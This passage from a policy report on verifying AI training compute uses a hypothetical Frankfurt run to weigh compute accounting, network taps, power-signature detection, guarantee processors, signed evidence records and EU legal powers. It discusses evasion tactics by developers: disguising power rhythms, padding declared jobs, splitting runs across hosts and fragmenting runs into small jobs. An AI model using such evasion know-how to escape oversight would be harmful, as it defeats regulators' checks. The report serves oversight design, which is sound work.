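Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add between 2% and 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly from making the training deterministic. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Their blueprint has not yet been demonstrated in a working system.

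They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, for a whole language model in the arithmetic GPUs use. Their first target is only a million parameters, and they accept that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

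Hardware faults are another of the 13 problems, because GPUs occasionally make silent errors that look the same as tampering. At the rates Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite, the Frankfurt run would have between 7 and 72 such errors. The regulator would need a way to distinguish them from tampering.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Even a perfect proof of the declared run would not reveal a second run on other chips. Compute accounting could reveal it if the regulator applied it to the host's whole facility.

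Suppose the Frankfurt host has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the host and its tenants can explain 97% of these, 216,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At the rate of the example run, those hours could provide about 3 × 10^23 operations, three times the Commission's marker for a general-purpose model. The host and its tenants would have to explain slightly more than 99% of the chip-hours to bring the remainder below that marker.

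For the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 operations, a much rougher account would be enough, because a hidden run of that size would need almost the whole facility for a month. But a developer could spread the run over many months. If 3% of the chip-hours went unexplained every month for a year, they would add up to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

Verifying the explanations is harder than adding up the hours. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilisation can vary from below 1% to about 90% of its peak, so the hours alone do not show how much work it did. They write that a regulator can assume declared jobs ran efficiently and question any extra hours, estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, or check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared job.

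The Frankfurt firm used 72,000 chip-hours for a hidden job, then reported a lower efficiency for its main run. The regulator could expose the job by assuming an efficiency of its own. If it assumed 45% of peak, it would accept about 640,000 chip-hours for the declared run and ask about the other 80,000. However, an honest firm that achieved only 40% would have to answer the same question. Timing a re-run would help. If the sampled segments ran at 44% of peak on the same type of machine, the firm would have to explain why its average was lower. Crashes or slow storage could be innocent reasons, and should appear in the host's logs.

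A dishonest firm could also make the declared job seem larger by submitting a program padded with useless calculations that it never ran. The regulator would have to check the code for such padding.

The host would also need evidence about idle chips. If a fifth of its capacity had no customer in June, it would have to show that those 1.44 million chip-hours went unused. Electricity meters on each server could help, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

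### Recording network traffic

A hidden job needs data, and somebody usually wants to move the finished model out of the data centre. A network tap records the traffic passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device for the connections between a data centre and the outside world that hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the contents. The verifier can later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching contents to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared jobs would have produced them.

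A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, lets the operator watch the hashes leave and confirm that the device sends nothing else. The device also rewrites the packets' headers and changes their timing, because an operator could hide messages in either.

A network tap at the edge of the building makes it harder to get the result of a hidden job out unnoticed, provided that guards also stop people from carrying out disks, but it does not prevent the job itself. A common 100-gigabit connection can transmit a 70-billion-parameter model (140 gigabytes) in about 11 seconds.

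Taps inside the data centre would show more of the training itself, but they could keep only a sample of the traffic or hashes of it. At the speeds Baker and colleagues give for connections between servers, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte disk about every ten seconds. Taps between individual chips would require changes to proprietary equipment.

Taps also conflict with confidential computing, which encrypts the data that GPUs send each other. A regulator could still hash the encrypted traffic, but could not compare it with a re-run unless the tenant kept the keys and used them inside a secure facility.

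Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system that combines taps with random challenges and re-computation on isolated computers. The parts could in principle be bought off the shelf, and the system would not depend on any digital chip that both sides had to trust. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the computers it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The system would still need guards and inspections. Cankaya presents it as a draft for other experts to criticise.

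### Measuring power

In each training step, the chips calculate and then exchange their results. They use less power during the exchange, so a large run's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. The detector needs only a meter on the facility's power supply that takes at least two readings a second.

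In simulations, the detector recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to hide a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, training hidden this way needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same quality.

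Nobody has yet tested the detector on measurements from a real facility with many GPUs. It detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other jobs with a similar cycle can trigger it. An operator with large enough batteries could smooth out the rhythm entirely.

The method suits a facility that claims to do no large-scale training. In the main simulations, one job accounted for 90% of the AI computing's peak power, and Kimpson and colleagues tested no share below 20%. The Frankfurt firm rents 10% of the host's chips, and its hidden job would occupy about 1%. Other tenants would also be training models openly. A meter on each rack would be more useful there, because the regulator could check the actual power use of racks that the host lists as idle or running finished models against that list.

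### Guarantee processors

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip or group of chips. This guarantee processor would have access to all the data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip. The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their records and sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train", without giving the exact number. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key.

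Such devices could make negative claims much easier to check. If each of the 10,000 chips in Frankfurt had one, the regulator could ask for a signed list of every job run on them. As with other open hardware, anyone could inspect the design, but the manufacturing would be harder to check.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain unsolved and early versions might have to compromise on security. The devices could also enforce rules, such as by refusing to run a job without a licence. Customers who already see location tracking as a step towards remote control would have more reason to object to devices with this ability.

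### What a shared cloud adds

To account for all 10,000 chips, the regulator needs information about tenants it has no reason to suspect. The Frankfurt firm rents only 1,000 of the chips, and a bank, a drug company and a competing AI developer might rent the rest. A tap would hash their traffic as well. The host could not answer later challenges by itself, because it usually cannot read the tenants' data and the tenants may have deleted it. So each tenant would have to store its own records in case the regulator chose to check them.

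The regulator could limit the intrusion by working in stages. The host could first report the chip-hours on each account under a code number, along with the readings from its power meters. The regulator would ask for a tenant's identity and job records only if the figures did not match or a random draw selected that tenant. Most tenants would reveal little, but a job that a tenant had falsely described as ordinary might pass the first stage.

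Tenants also use GPUs for work other than AI, such as weather models, simulations of new drugs and video effects. Baker and colleagues suggest moving this work to other types of chips, classifying it from its code, or re-running samples of it. A weather model saves its state at intervals, so a verifier can repeat a segment much as it would for training. But the regulator would need a method for each common type of job, and an unusual job could remain unexplained even if no one had done anything wrong.

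A cloud account also contains many failed and abandoned jobs. The firm's finished model does not depend on them, so re-running the final training record would leave them out. These jobs can still use thousands of chip-hours, and the firm would have to keep records of them too.

If a developer split a training run between two hosts, each host could account for all its own chip-hours without revealing the run's total. To link the two jobs, the regulator would have to notice that they regularly exchanged weights, or match the hash of a file sent by one host to the hash of a file received by the other. Both hosts would therefore have to use compatible records and hash the same units of data.

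In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest limiting the bandwidth between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that each group can run finished models but the groups cannot efficiently train a large one together. This could work in a facility that only runs finished models, but the Frankfurt host sells its tenants the fast connections that such a limit would remove.

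### What needs new hardware

Three long reports compare these methods. One is by Baker and colleagues for RAND, and another is by Scher and Thiergart for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The third, *Verification for International AI Governance*, is by Harack, Trager and colleagues for a research programme at Oxford.

| Report | Little or no new hardware | Additions to existing data centres | New chips or redesigned equipment |
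|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues (RAND) | Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, intelligence work | Power sensors, some network taps, a separate trusted cluster for analysis | Taps on all traffic between chips; probably reliable security features inside chips |
| Scher and Thiergart (MIRI) | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras; bandwidth limits with minor changes | A trusted data centre for re-runs; one version of the guarantee processor | Chips that can securely report their own location |
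| Harack and colleagues (Oxford) | Agreements to pool resources, and some to share knowledge or chips | Special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked | Not required for their main scheme for data centres |

All three say verifiers need a secure place to analyse or re-run a developer's work without exposing its secrets. They differ more on what can replace technology that does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart emphasise physical access, because inspectors who can enter a building and count the chips don't have to wait for chips that report their own location. Baker and colleagues rely more on staff, because a large training project usually involves hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. But they doubt this would work against a small, loyal group.

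Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules for computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around most of the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful that verification could start early, but only if governments allow intrusive inspections. In 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one type of guarantee processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* still considered many of the approaches unready for use at scale, and named evidence about training as a direction for future research.

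### When the verifier is a domestic regulator

These reports mostly concern a hypothetical pair of rival states. Each assumes that the other's government, AI companies and chip designers may all be working together to deceive it, and neither can send police into the other's data centres. A European regulator dealing with the Frankfurt firm is in a much stronger position. Shavit points out that governments can impose civil and criminal penalties on domestic companies and often require them to keep records.

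The firm and its host are also separate companies with different interests. A host that faces its own penalties has little reason to falsify its power readings for one customer. The regulator can question both companies' staff separately and protect anyone who reports a violation. Unlike a rival state, the regulator may also be willing to trust Nvidia's hardware for a sample re-run. The re-run could then take place in a confidential virtual machine on the host's own chips, without needing a neutral data centre.

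A domestic regulator can also manage with fewer samples, because it only has to make lying unprofitable. In the earlier example of a €2 million contract and a €15 million fine, a detection chance of just over 13% would be enough. If 1% of the segments were false, the regulator would need to re-run only 15 randomly chosen segments, which would take about 1,500 chip-hours. This assumes that a failed re-run always leads to the full fine. A firm that could blame a faulty chip would be harder to deter, so the regulator would want more samples and a fixed procedure for investigating mismatches.

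Legal powers do not solve the technical problems of re-running reinforcement learning or recognising a disguised job, and they are weaker abroad. If the firm had split its run between Frankfurt and Singapore, a German regulator could order it to hand over the records from both sites but could send inspectors only to Frankfurt. The regulator would need Singapore's help, or evidence it could check remotely, to verify the work done there.

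## What one common evidence record would contain

A regulator investigating the Frankfurt run could collect an audit report, a storage log, a set of attestations and a list of reply times, each in a different format. All four could be accurate and still describe different chips or jobs. A common record would link all the evidence to the same run and list who vouches for each piece.

### What each kind of evidence shows

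The table pairs the four claims with the kinds of evidence. Each entry gives what the evidence shows, whom the regulator has to trust, and whether it works today.

| Claim | Documents and audits | Logs and bills | Hardware attestation | Reply timing | Re-runs and compute accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the computing took place | The address in a contract, or machines an auditor saw. Trust the host or the auditor. Works now. | The host's region label. Trust the host. Works now. | Which chips a machine used, but not where they were. Trust the chip makers. Works now, one machine at a time. | A chip's greatest possible distance from a landmark. Trust the chip's keys and the landmark's operator. Tested on network connections; signed replies probably need new firmware. | Nothing |
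| Which data was read, and by whom | The firm's description of its data, and whether staff followed access rules. Trust the firm or the auditor. Works now. | Which account requested which file. Trust the host. Works now if the tenant turned logging on. | A hash of the data a job read. Trust the chip makers and whoever reviewed the program. Prototype on one GPU. | Nothing | Whether sampled batches lead to the recorded weights. Trust whoever repeats the work. Tested on small jobs. |
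| How much computing, and for whom | The developer's estimate and the customer's account of its owners. Trust the firm. Works now. | Chip-hours on each account. Trust the host. Works now. | Nothing until chips can sign a count of their operations | Nothing | Chip-hours in the facility that nobody has explained. Trust the host's meters and chip count. Partly works now. |
| Which model resulted | The firm's statement, or an auditor's comparison of hashes. Trust the firm or the auditor. Works now. | The hash of the last file the job wrote. Trust the host. Works once hosts log it. | A signed link from data and program to model. Trust the chip makers. Prototype on one GPU. | Nothing | Whether sampled steps produce the promised checkpoints. Trust whoever repeats the work. Tested on small jobs. |

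Most methods that work today depend on the host or the firm. Attestation and re-runs depend on them much less, but nobody has shown that either can cover a run with 1,000 GPUs. No technical method establishes who the computing was for, so that part of the claim still depends on customer checks.

### A minimum record for one run

No standards body has published a record that covers all four claims. The record below is this report's own, but most of its parts come from existing designs. The hashes of the data, configuration and model follow *AIBoMGen*, whose training platform records them automatically. The run identifier and the link from model to data resemble fields in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF. The data hash that does not depend on reading order comes from PAL\*M, and the location check comes from Alpay and Alpay's tests.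 Hosts already keep chip-hours as billing data, according to Heim and colleagues.

The entries are invented to fit the example run.

| Item | Entry for the Frankfurt run | Who issues it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | A number issued before 1 June, with links to any earlier or later run of the same model | Regulator | Host, which attaches the number to the job |
| Customer | The firm's legal name and owners | Firm | Host, against payments and company registers |
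| Chip identities | 1,000 H100s in 125 machines | Host | An inspector who recorded them before the run, and Nvidia's certificates |
| Location measurements | 600 signed replies, 20 a day from randomly chosen chips; the slowest took 1.2 milliseconds, which means within 120 km | Regulator's landmark | Operator of a second landmark |
| Dataset hashes | Hashes of the hospitals' records and of the 400 tokenised files | Hospitals for the records, firm for the tokenised files | An auditor who repeats part of the conversion |
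| Access-log commitment | One log root a minute; 50,000 file reads in total | Host, plus the hospitals for their own log | Outside witnesses |
| Configuration | Hashes of the software and settings; 70 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | Firm | A code reviewer, and re-runs of 300 segments |
| Model hash | Hashes of the last checkpoint and of the released model | Host for the checkpoint, firm for the release | Regulator, which repeats any step in between |
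| Chip-hours | 720,000, or about 1.0 × 10^24 operations at 40% of peak | Host | Firm, which pays the bill, and readings from power meters |

The record would be small and contain no patient data or weights. Its 43,200 log roots would take up about 1.4 megabytes. It could include hashes of the attestation reports instead of the full reports, provided somebody keeps the reports for as long as a complaint might arise.

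The last two columns adapt an idea from another IETF draft, *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), which sorts the fields of a signed receipt by how a reader could check them. A self-asserted field has only the issuer's signature behind it. Anyone who holds the original file or a known reference value can confirm an externally corroborable field. An attestation-corroborable field means little until a verifier compares it with the hardware's signed report. In the Frankfurt record, the hospitals can recompute the hashes of their own records, while the firm's account of its owners is largely self-asserted.

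Tsyrulnikov recounts that an earlier version of a related IETF format let devices state their own security level. The working group removed the field because such a statement proves nothing. A training record should likewise leave out fields that contain only the developer's own claims. Sharif's sample dataset record, however, includes one in which the developer declares that all the data is licensed.

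The record also has to state how the issuer computed each hash. Tsyrulnikov allows three methods for a model: hashing a single file, joining several files in a fixed order and hashing the result, or hashing a list of the files' own hashes. If the host used one method and the firm another, the same model would look like two different ones.

### Why the issuers should have different interests

A second signature on a claim adds little if both signers would gain from the same lie. But the host loses money if it bills too few chip-hours, and the firm loses money if it accepts too many, so a figure that both have signed is probably close to the truth unless they have made a side deal.

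The host and the firm have much less reason to disagree about location. If Frankfurt were full and Zurich had spare chips, moving the job would keep the firm on schedule and save the host from losing a customer. The regulator therefore needs a landmark that neither company runs.

Two items of evidence are less likely to both be false when the parties supplying them act independently. If each party would falsify its item in one run out of ten, both items would be false in only one run out of a hundred, compared with one out of ten if one party copied its item from the other.

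Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, surveys verification methods and similarly concludes that none gives complete assurance alone, but that methods from largely independent layers can back each other up. The layers may be less independent than they look. In the Frankfurt record, the chip identities and the signed location replies both rely on Nvidia's keys, so one leaked key could undermine both. The record should name the root of trust for each item so that a regulator can spot such overlaps. An inspector's count of the chips would be a check that doesn't depend on Nvidia.

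Signatures help only if the regulator knows whose keys to accept. Guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) recommends that developers make signed claims about their models, and explains that readers must first decide whether to trust the signer.

### Three departures from the declared run

**The host moves the job to another region.** A cooling fault in Frankfurt leads the host to run the job in Zurich from 11 to 20 June. If the host's software records the region accurately, the region label in the job log changes and the regulator sees the move at once.

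If the host rewrites the label, the chip identities will still show the discrepancy, because the attestation reports from those ten days come from chips that are not on the list. The location measurements will not show it, because the registered chips still respond from Frankfurt. If the host had moved the registered chips to Zurich, about 300 km away, their replies would have taken at least 3 milliseconds.

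The hospitals could also notice. If they encrypt the files and keep the keys, 125 unfamiliar machines would each request the keys to 400 files, producing 50,000 extra requests. Without encryption, the host could copy each file to Zurich once and distribute it there, so the hospitals' log would contain only 400 extra reads, as many as one replacement machine would cause.

**Somebody copies the hospitals' files before training begins.** A contractor downloads them on 20 May. Every item in the evidence record still agrees, because copying a file does not change its hash, and the chips, their location, the chip-hours and the model are all as declared. The access log shows the download only if logging had already started, and if the hospitals delivered the files on a disk, there may be no log at all.

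Of the three departures, training a second model on the copy is the only one the record would not reveal. That model could even have a flawless record of its own. Converting the text slightly differently would change every hash, so a search for the hospitals' hashes would find nothing. Sharif defines a way to prove that a document was in a training dataset, but no way to prove that one was absent. The regulator could test the second model for signs that it had memorised patients' records, but would first have to suspect it.

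**The firm does part of the training at a second host.** After the 30 days in Frankfurt, the firm trains for another 15 days on 1,000 H100s elsewhere, then releases the model with only the Frankfurt record. That record has no gap, because the Frankfurt host can account for all of its own chip-hours.

The model hashes would not match, because the released model is not the last Frankfurt checkpoint. The firm might explain that it had compressed the model before release. The regulator could repeat the compression, which takes far less computing than training, and would get a different result. Sharif proposes a signed record for this step that lists the hashes before and after compression, the tool used and the error introduced in each layer.

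A check of the training arithmetic might not help. If the firm declared all 3.6 trillion tokens it had used against the Frankfurt chip-hours, the chips would appear to have run at 58% of peak, just inside the usual range. A timed re-run that reached only 40% of peak would expose the discrepancy.

The second host's work would be harder to detect in the middle of the run. If the firm sent the second host a checkpoint and later resumed from a more advanced one, only one segment would be false, and a random sample of re-runs would probably miss it. If both hosts trained at the same time, they would have to exchange weights, but perhaps not often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a distributed run whose sites synchronised only every 38 minutes. It also cites a calculation that a developer could disguise a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each.

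If the firm never released the model, the regulator would have no second hash to compare, but it might still find the payment. Ruiloba Portilla lists financial audits among the supporting methods, though a firm can forge documents. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the extra 360,000 chip-hours would cost $720,000, which a small firm would struggle to hide in its accounts.

### How much exists as a standard

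Formats exist for many of the individual items, but developers seldom combine them. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe that claims about a model's training are rarely tied cryptographically to the files they describe.

Tsyrulnikov's draft specifies the signed record most precisely, but it covers inference (running a finished model) rather than training. A program inside a protected virtual machine signs one receipt for each request it answers. The receipt has 16 required fields, including hashes of the model, the request, the response and the machine's attestation document. It has no fields for location or chip-hours.

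The attestation covers only the CPU side. A receipt from a machine with an H100 doesn't show whether the GPU was in confidential mode, and the draft forbids anyone to claim that it does. This gap would matter more for training, where GPUs do nearly all the calculation. The attestation also usually dates from when the program started, so a valid receipt does not prove that a particular request ran at a particular time.

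A training version could hash the starting checkpoint and the batches instead of the request, and the next checkpoint instead of the response. The Frankfurt run would then produce 7,200 receipts. Typical receipts are under a kilobyte, so the set would take at most about 7 megabytes. The draft requires verifiers to reject any receipt with an unknown field. This keeps receipts uniform, but adding even one field for location would require a new version.

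Tsyrulnikov states that a transparency log cannot detect a receipt that the issuer never submitted, so the log cannot show that the set of receipts is complete. The receipts carry sequence numbers, but these reset when the program restarts, and a compromised program can write any number.

The draft is an individual proposal that expires on 6 January 2027 unless its author renews it. An IETF disclosure lists Tsyrulnikov as the holder of, or applicant for, a related patent and gives an email address for licensing questions. A regulator that wanted an open format would need to know the licence terms before requiring this one.

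Sharif's draft goes back to training. The developer signs a Merkle root of the dataset, then signs the model's hash together with a run identifier and the hash of the dataset record. The draft has no fields for the training chips, their location or the hours used, and it includes hardware attestation only when the developer deploys the finished model. The developer holds the keys at every stage. Another individual draft, *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), includes claims about where a model's training data came from. Messous works for Huawei. The expiry date was 27 August 2026 for Messous's draft and 2 October for Sharif's.

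*AIBoMGen* comes closer to a record that the developer cannot write for itself. Its platform issues the record in the CycloneDX format. To stop developers from interfering, the platform lets them run only approved training programs, not their own code. Few developers of large models would accept that. The design also treats the platform as a neutral observer, but the host would normally own the platform in a commercial cloud. *AIBoMGen* suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform.

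*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) instead uses protected hardware and a transparency log, so that developers need not rely on a locked-down platform. Its prototype tracks a model from training to deployment. According to *AIBoMGen*, Atlas and two similar systems, Laminator and AICert, do not produce their records in a standard format for listing AI components. A regulator that accepted records from all of them would have to convert each system's format separately.

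### Machine-readable evidence in FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, is already replacing documents with machine-readable evidence. Under its older process, providers submitted packages of hundreds or thousands of pages, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026).

Reviewers did not always learn what they needed from long packages. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that government reviewers complained in 2024 about missing security documentation for a large Microsoft cloud product. The reviewers could not vouch for its security, but FedRAMP authorised it anyway.

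Under the new process, FedRAMP 20x, providers report against a set of security indicators. If a rule has a schema (a template specifying the fields a file must contain), FedRAMP (2026) requires the provider's file to match it. A program can then reject an incomplete file before a person reads it. The schemas set only minimum requirements, and a file that matches its schema can still contain false information.

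FedRAMP released the final rules and schemas on 24 June 2026. They become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and the older route stays open until 11 June, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026). The AI company Perplexity has received the first full certification in Class C, which roughly matches the old "moderate" level. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports seven full certifications in the entry-level Class A at the start of November and none in Classes B or D. Nearly 100 products had begun the process. FedRAMP is still changing the programme, and its change log (2026) lists updates to the Class A rules on 3 December.

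In its first pilot, FedRAMP let about ten providers decide how to present their data. After the second, it found that reviews went much faster when providers used consistent schemas, defined in advance what counted as a failure, and had an assessor examine the code behind their automated checks. For the Frankfurt run, the regulator could likewise set limits before 1 June, such as a reply slower than 2 milliseconds or more than 400 unexplained file reads, so that neither side could adjust them after seeing the results. The regulator would also need staff who can use the files. In May, FedTech reported that most federal agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package.

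FedRAMP's contents would not transfer as easily as its format. Its *Key Security Indicators* (2026) cover how a provider runs its service, including whether it reviews its staff's security training, but they do not track an individual customer's job. FedRAMP 20x is vendor-neutral in that the government chooses the contents and publishes the format, but providers supply most of the evidence. They choose the platform that holds it, and it usually remains their intellectual property, according to FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026). FedRAMP holds providers responsible for the evidence's accuracy and completeness, even when an outside assessor has helped.

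### How soon the parts could be ready

Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published two surveys in 2026 that rate how mature such methods are. The first, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, covers 20 mechanisms. The table applies that survey's ratings to the items in the Frankfurt record.

| Rating | Methods | Items they would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, coarse power monitoring | Chip-hours, a count of the chips |
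| Near-term | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by software | Customer, chip identities, location |
| Requires research and development | Attestation of training jobs, proof of training, counting operations on the chip | Attested data and model hashes, a signed total of operations |

The survey cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that replacing enough older chips would take another four years. The total is five and a half to eight years, which Ansari gives as six to eight or more. Billing records and inspections need no new chips, so a regulator could start with those.

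The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, not a survey of experts. Some depend heavily on circumstances. For example, software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic is rated deployable in cooperative clouds, where it has reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody had systematically tested it against customers who disguise their jobs.

The survey is also inconsistent about attestation. Its ratings table puts attestation of training jobs under research and development, but a later passage lists it among methods that are deployable or near-term. The survey's claim that confidential computing does not yet work across several GPUs is out of date, since Asad and Grunseid trained models in confidential mode on a server with eight. A run on 125 servers is still much harder, so the research and development rating may well be right for the Frankfurt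 case.

The second survey, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), covers 20 mechanisms for overseeing finished models. It gives rough times for two of its ratings, two to three years for near-term methods and five to ten years for those that need research. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Seven mechanisms are too few to establish much, and none of them concerned training.

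Ansari found that 15 of the 20 mechanisms are based on technology already in commercial use, but considered none of them adequate against a state that runs the model itself. In this survey, "currently deployable" means only that the underlying technology exists; a regulator might still be unable to rely on it against a company determined to deceive.

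## Legal questions: who may demand the evidence, from whom and at whose cost

The host would issue all or part of four of the nine items in the Frankfurt record, including the chip-hours and the access log. It has no commercial reason to show them to a regulator, and its contract with the firm probably requires it to keep them confidential. A regulator therefore needs the legal power to demand them from the host, and whether the regulator has that power depends on the law it is enforcing.

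### What the Commission can get from a host under the AI Act

The European Commission has no general power to demand records from a host that only rents out chips. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it sends requests for information to the model's provider or the provider's representative, even when the Act's scientific panel prompts the request, according to the Commission's text.

The Commission can still get some of the host's records through the firm, because a tenant can normally download its own invoices, job logs and storage logs. The host's signature would make these more convincing, because the firm could edit an unsigned file. But the firm could not supply records it has no right to see, such as the log of the host's administrators.

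If the European Commission goes on to evaluate the model itself, *Article 92* lets it request access through technical means that include source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that access can include the weights, everything the provider's employees can open, and "the infrastructure used for hosting the general-purpose AI model".

That phrase alone would not get the Commission into a rented data centre, because the provider has to grant access and a tenant cannot open rooms or logs that its contract keeps closed. It also seems to mean the machines that run the finished model, which may be in a different building from the ones that trained it. A developer that owns its data centre would have to open far more to the Commission than one that rents.

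The regulation also creates a problem for tamper-evident logs. During an evaluation, the Commission can make a provider turn off any logging that would record the Commission's own access. If it did so in Frankfurt, the log would have a gap that would normally suggest tampering, so a common standard would need a signed entry to mark official interruptions.

A host can also volunteer its records. The European Commission's rules on confidential documents cover material from any person, so a host that volunteers a document accepts that the accused AI provider may get access to it. Few hosts would do this to a paying customer, who might sue for breach of confidence.

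In July 2026, the EU gave the AI Office stronger powers over certain AI systems. The new article, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, lets officials enter an operator's business premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to retain data. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* defines "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A cloud host could be one of these, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI systems, but the AI Office would then be investigating the host's own products rather than a tenant's training run.

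According to Mondaq, the new powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If the Frankfurt firm's model was general-purpose and the firm built a hospital chatbot on it, the AI Office could probably search the firm's offices. It probably could not if the firm put the model into a medical device, because CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists systems covered by EU product legislation among the exceptions.

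It is unclear whether 125 rented machines would count as the firm's premises. Some of the powers in Article 75a come from an EU regulation on product safety, which refers to premises that a company uses for its business. The AI Office could argue that the firm uses the machines, but the host would reply that the firm buys a service and that its staff have never been inside the building.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The hidden model that used 72,000 chip-hours might therefore fall outside the Act as long as the firm kept it to itself. Privacy law would still apply to any patient records the firm used to train it.

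### How privacy regulators can reach the host

The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, gives regulators direct power over hosts. It applies to controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and to processors, which handle the data for them. A cloud host is normally a processor. Under Article 58, a data protection authority can order either to provide information, and can audit it and enter its premises, subject to national procedures. A German authority could therefore order the Frankfurt host to provide records of its administrators' sessions without going through the firm. A host that refused would risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

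Article 28 gives customers their own right to evidence. Their contract must require the processor to supply all the information needed to demonstrate compliance with that article, and to allow audits and inspections by the controller or an auditor it appoints. If the firm trains the model on the hospitals' behalf, the hospitals are the controllers, the firm is their processor and the host is a sub-processor. The firm must then impose the same data protection duties on the host, so the hospitals' audit right should extend to the host's machines through the two contracts. If the firm trains the model for its own purposes, it is itself a controller and holds the audit right against the host.

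In practice, hosts mostly satisfy Article 28 with standard reports. A host with thousands of customers cannot easily let each one send inspectors, and every visit could expose other customers' data. Large hosts therefore usually offer a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate first under their contracts. If the contract allows a visit at all, the customer often has to give notice and, because the GDPR has no rule on who bears the cost, pay for it.

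Article 28 also lets a processor cite an approved code of conduct or certification as part of its evidence, and national authorities approved two codes for cloud companies in 2021. These codes, like the standard reports, cover a host's general practices. A hospital that wants to know who opened its files on 14 June has to insist on more specific evidence, and it may not be a big enough customer to get it.

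Privacy authorities can use these powers only where personal data is involved. If the firm had trained a model on protein structures, the authorities would have had no reason to investigate.

Confidential computing protects data technically, but it could weaken the legal protection that the GDPR provides by regulating hosts. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes is not always personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people. A host that sees only encrypted memory could argue that it handles no personal data and so is not a processor. That argument may well fail, because the host still stores and moves the data for a controller.

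### DORA and the oversight of critical hosts

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It responds to their dependence on a few technology suppliers, which it regulates both directly and through their customers' contracts.

Article 30 of DORA lists the terms that a financial company's technology contracts must contain. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the company, its appointed auditor and its regulator inspect the supplier and copy relevant documents. Where an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance.

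If a bank had rented the 1,000 chips to train a fraud detector it considered critical, its regulator could have inspected the host under the bank's contract. The Frankfurt firm's regulator has no equivalent right under DORA, although the machines are the same.

Financial companies can also hold pooled audits, in which several customers of one host share an audit team and its results. If 20 banks split a €400,000 audit equally, each would pay €20,000. The auditors would probably test what the banks have in common, such as the host's access controls, rather than any one bank's training job. EU rules let financial companies accept certificates and existing audit reports, but for critical functions they may not rely on these alone over time.

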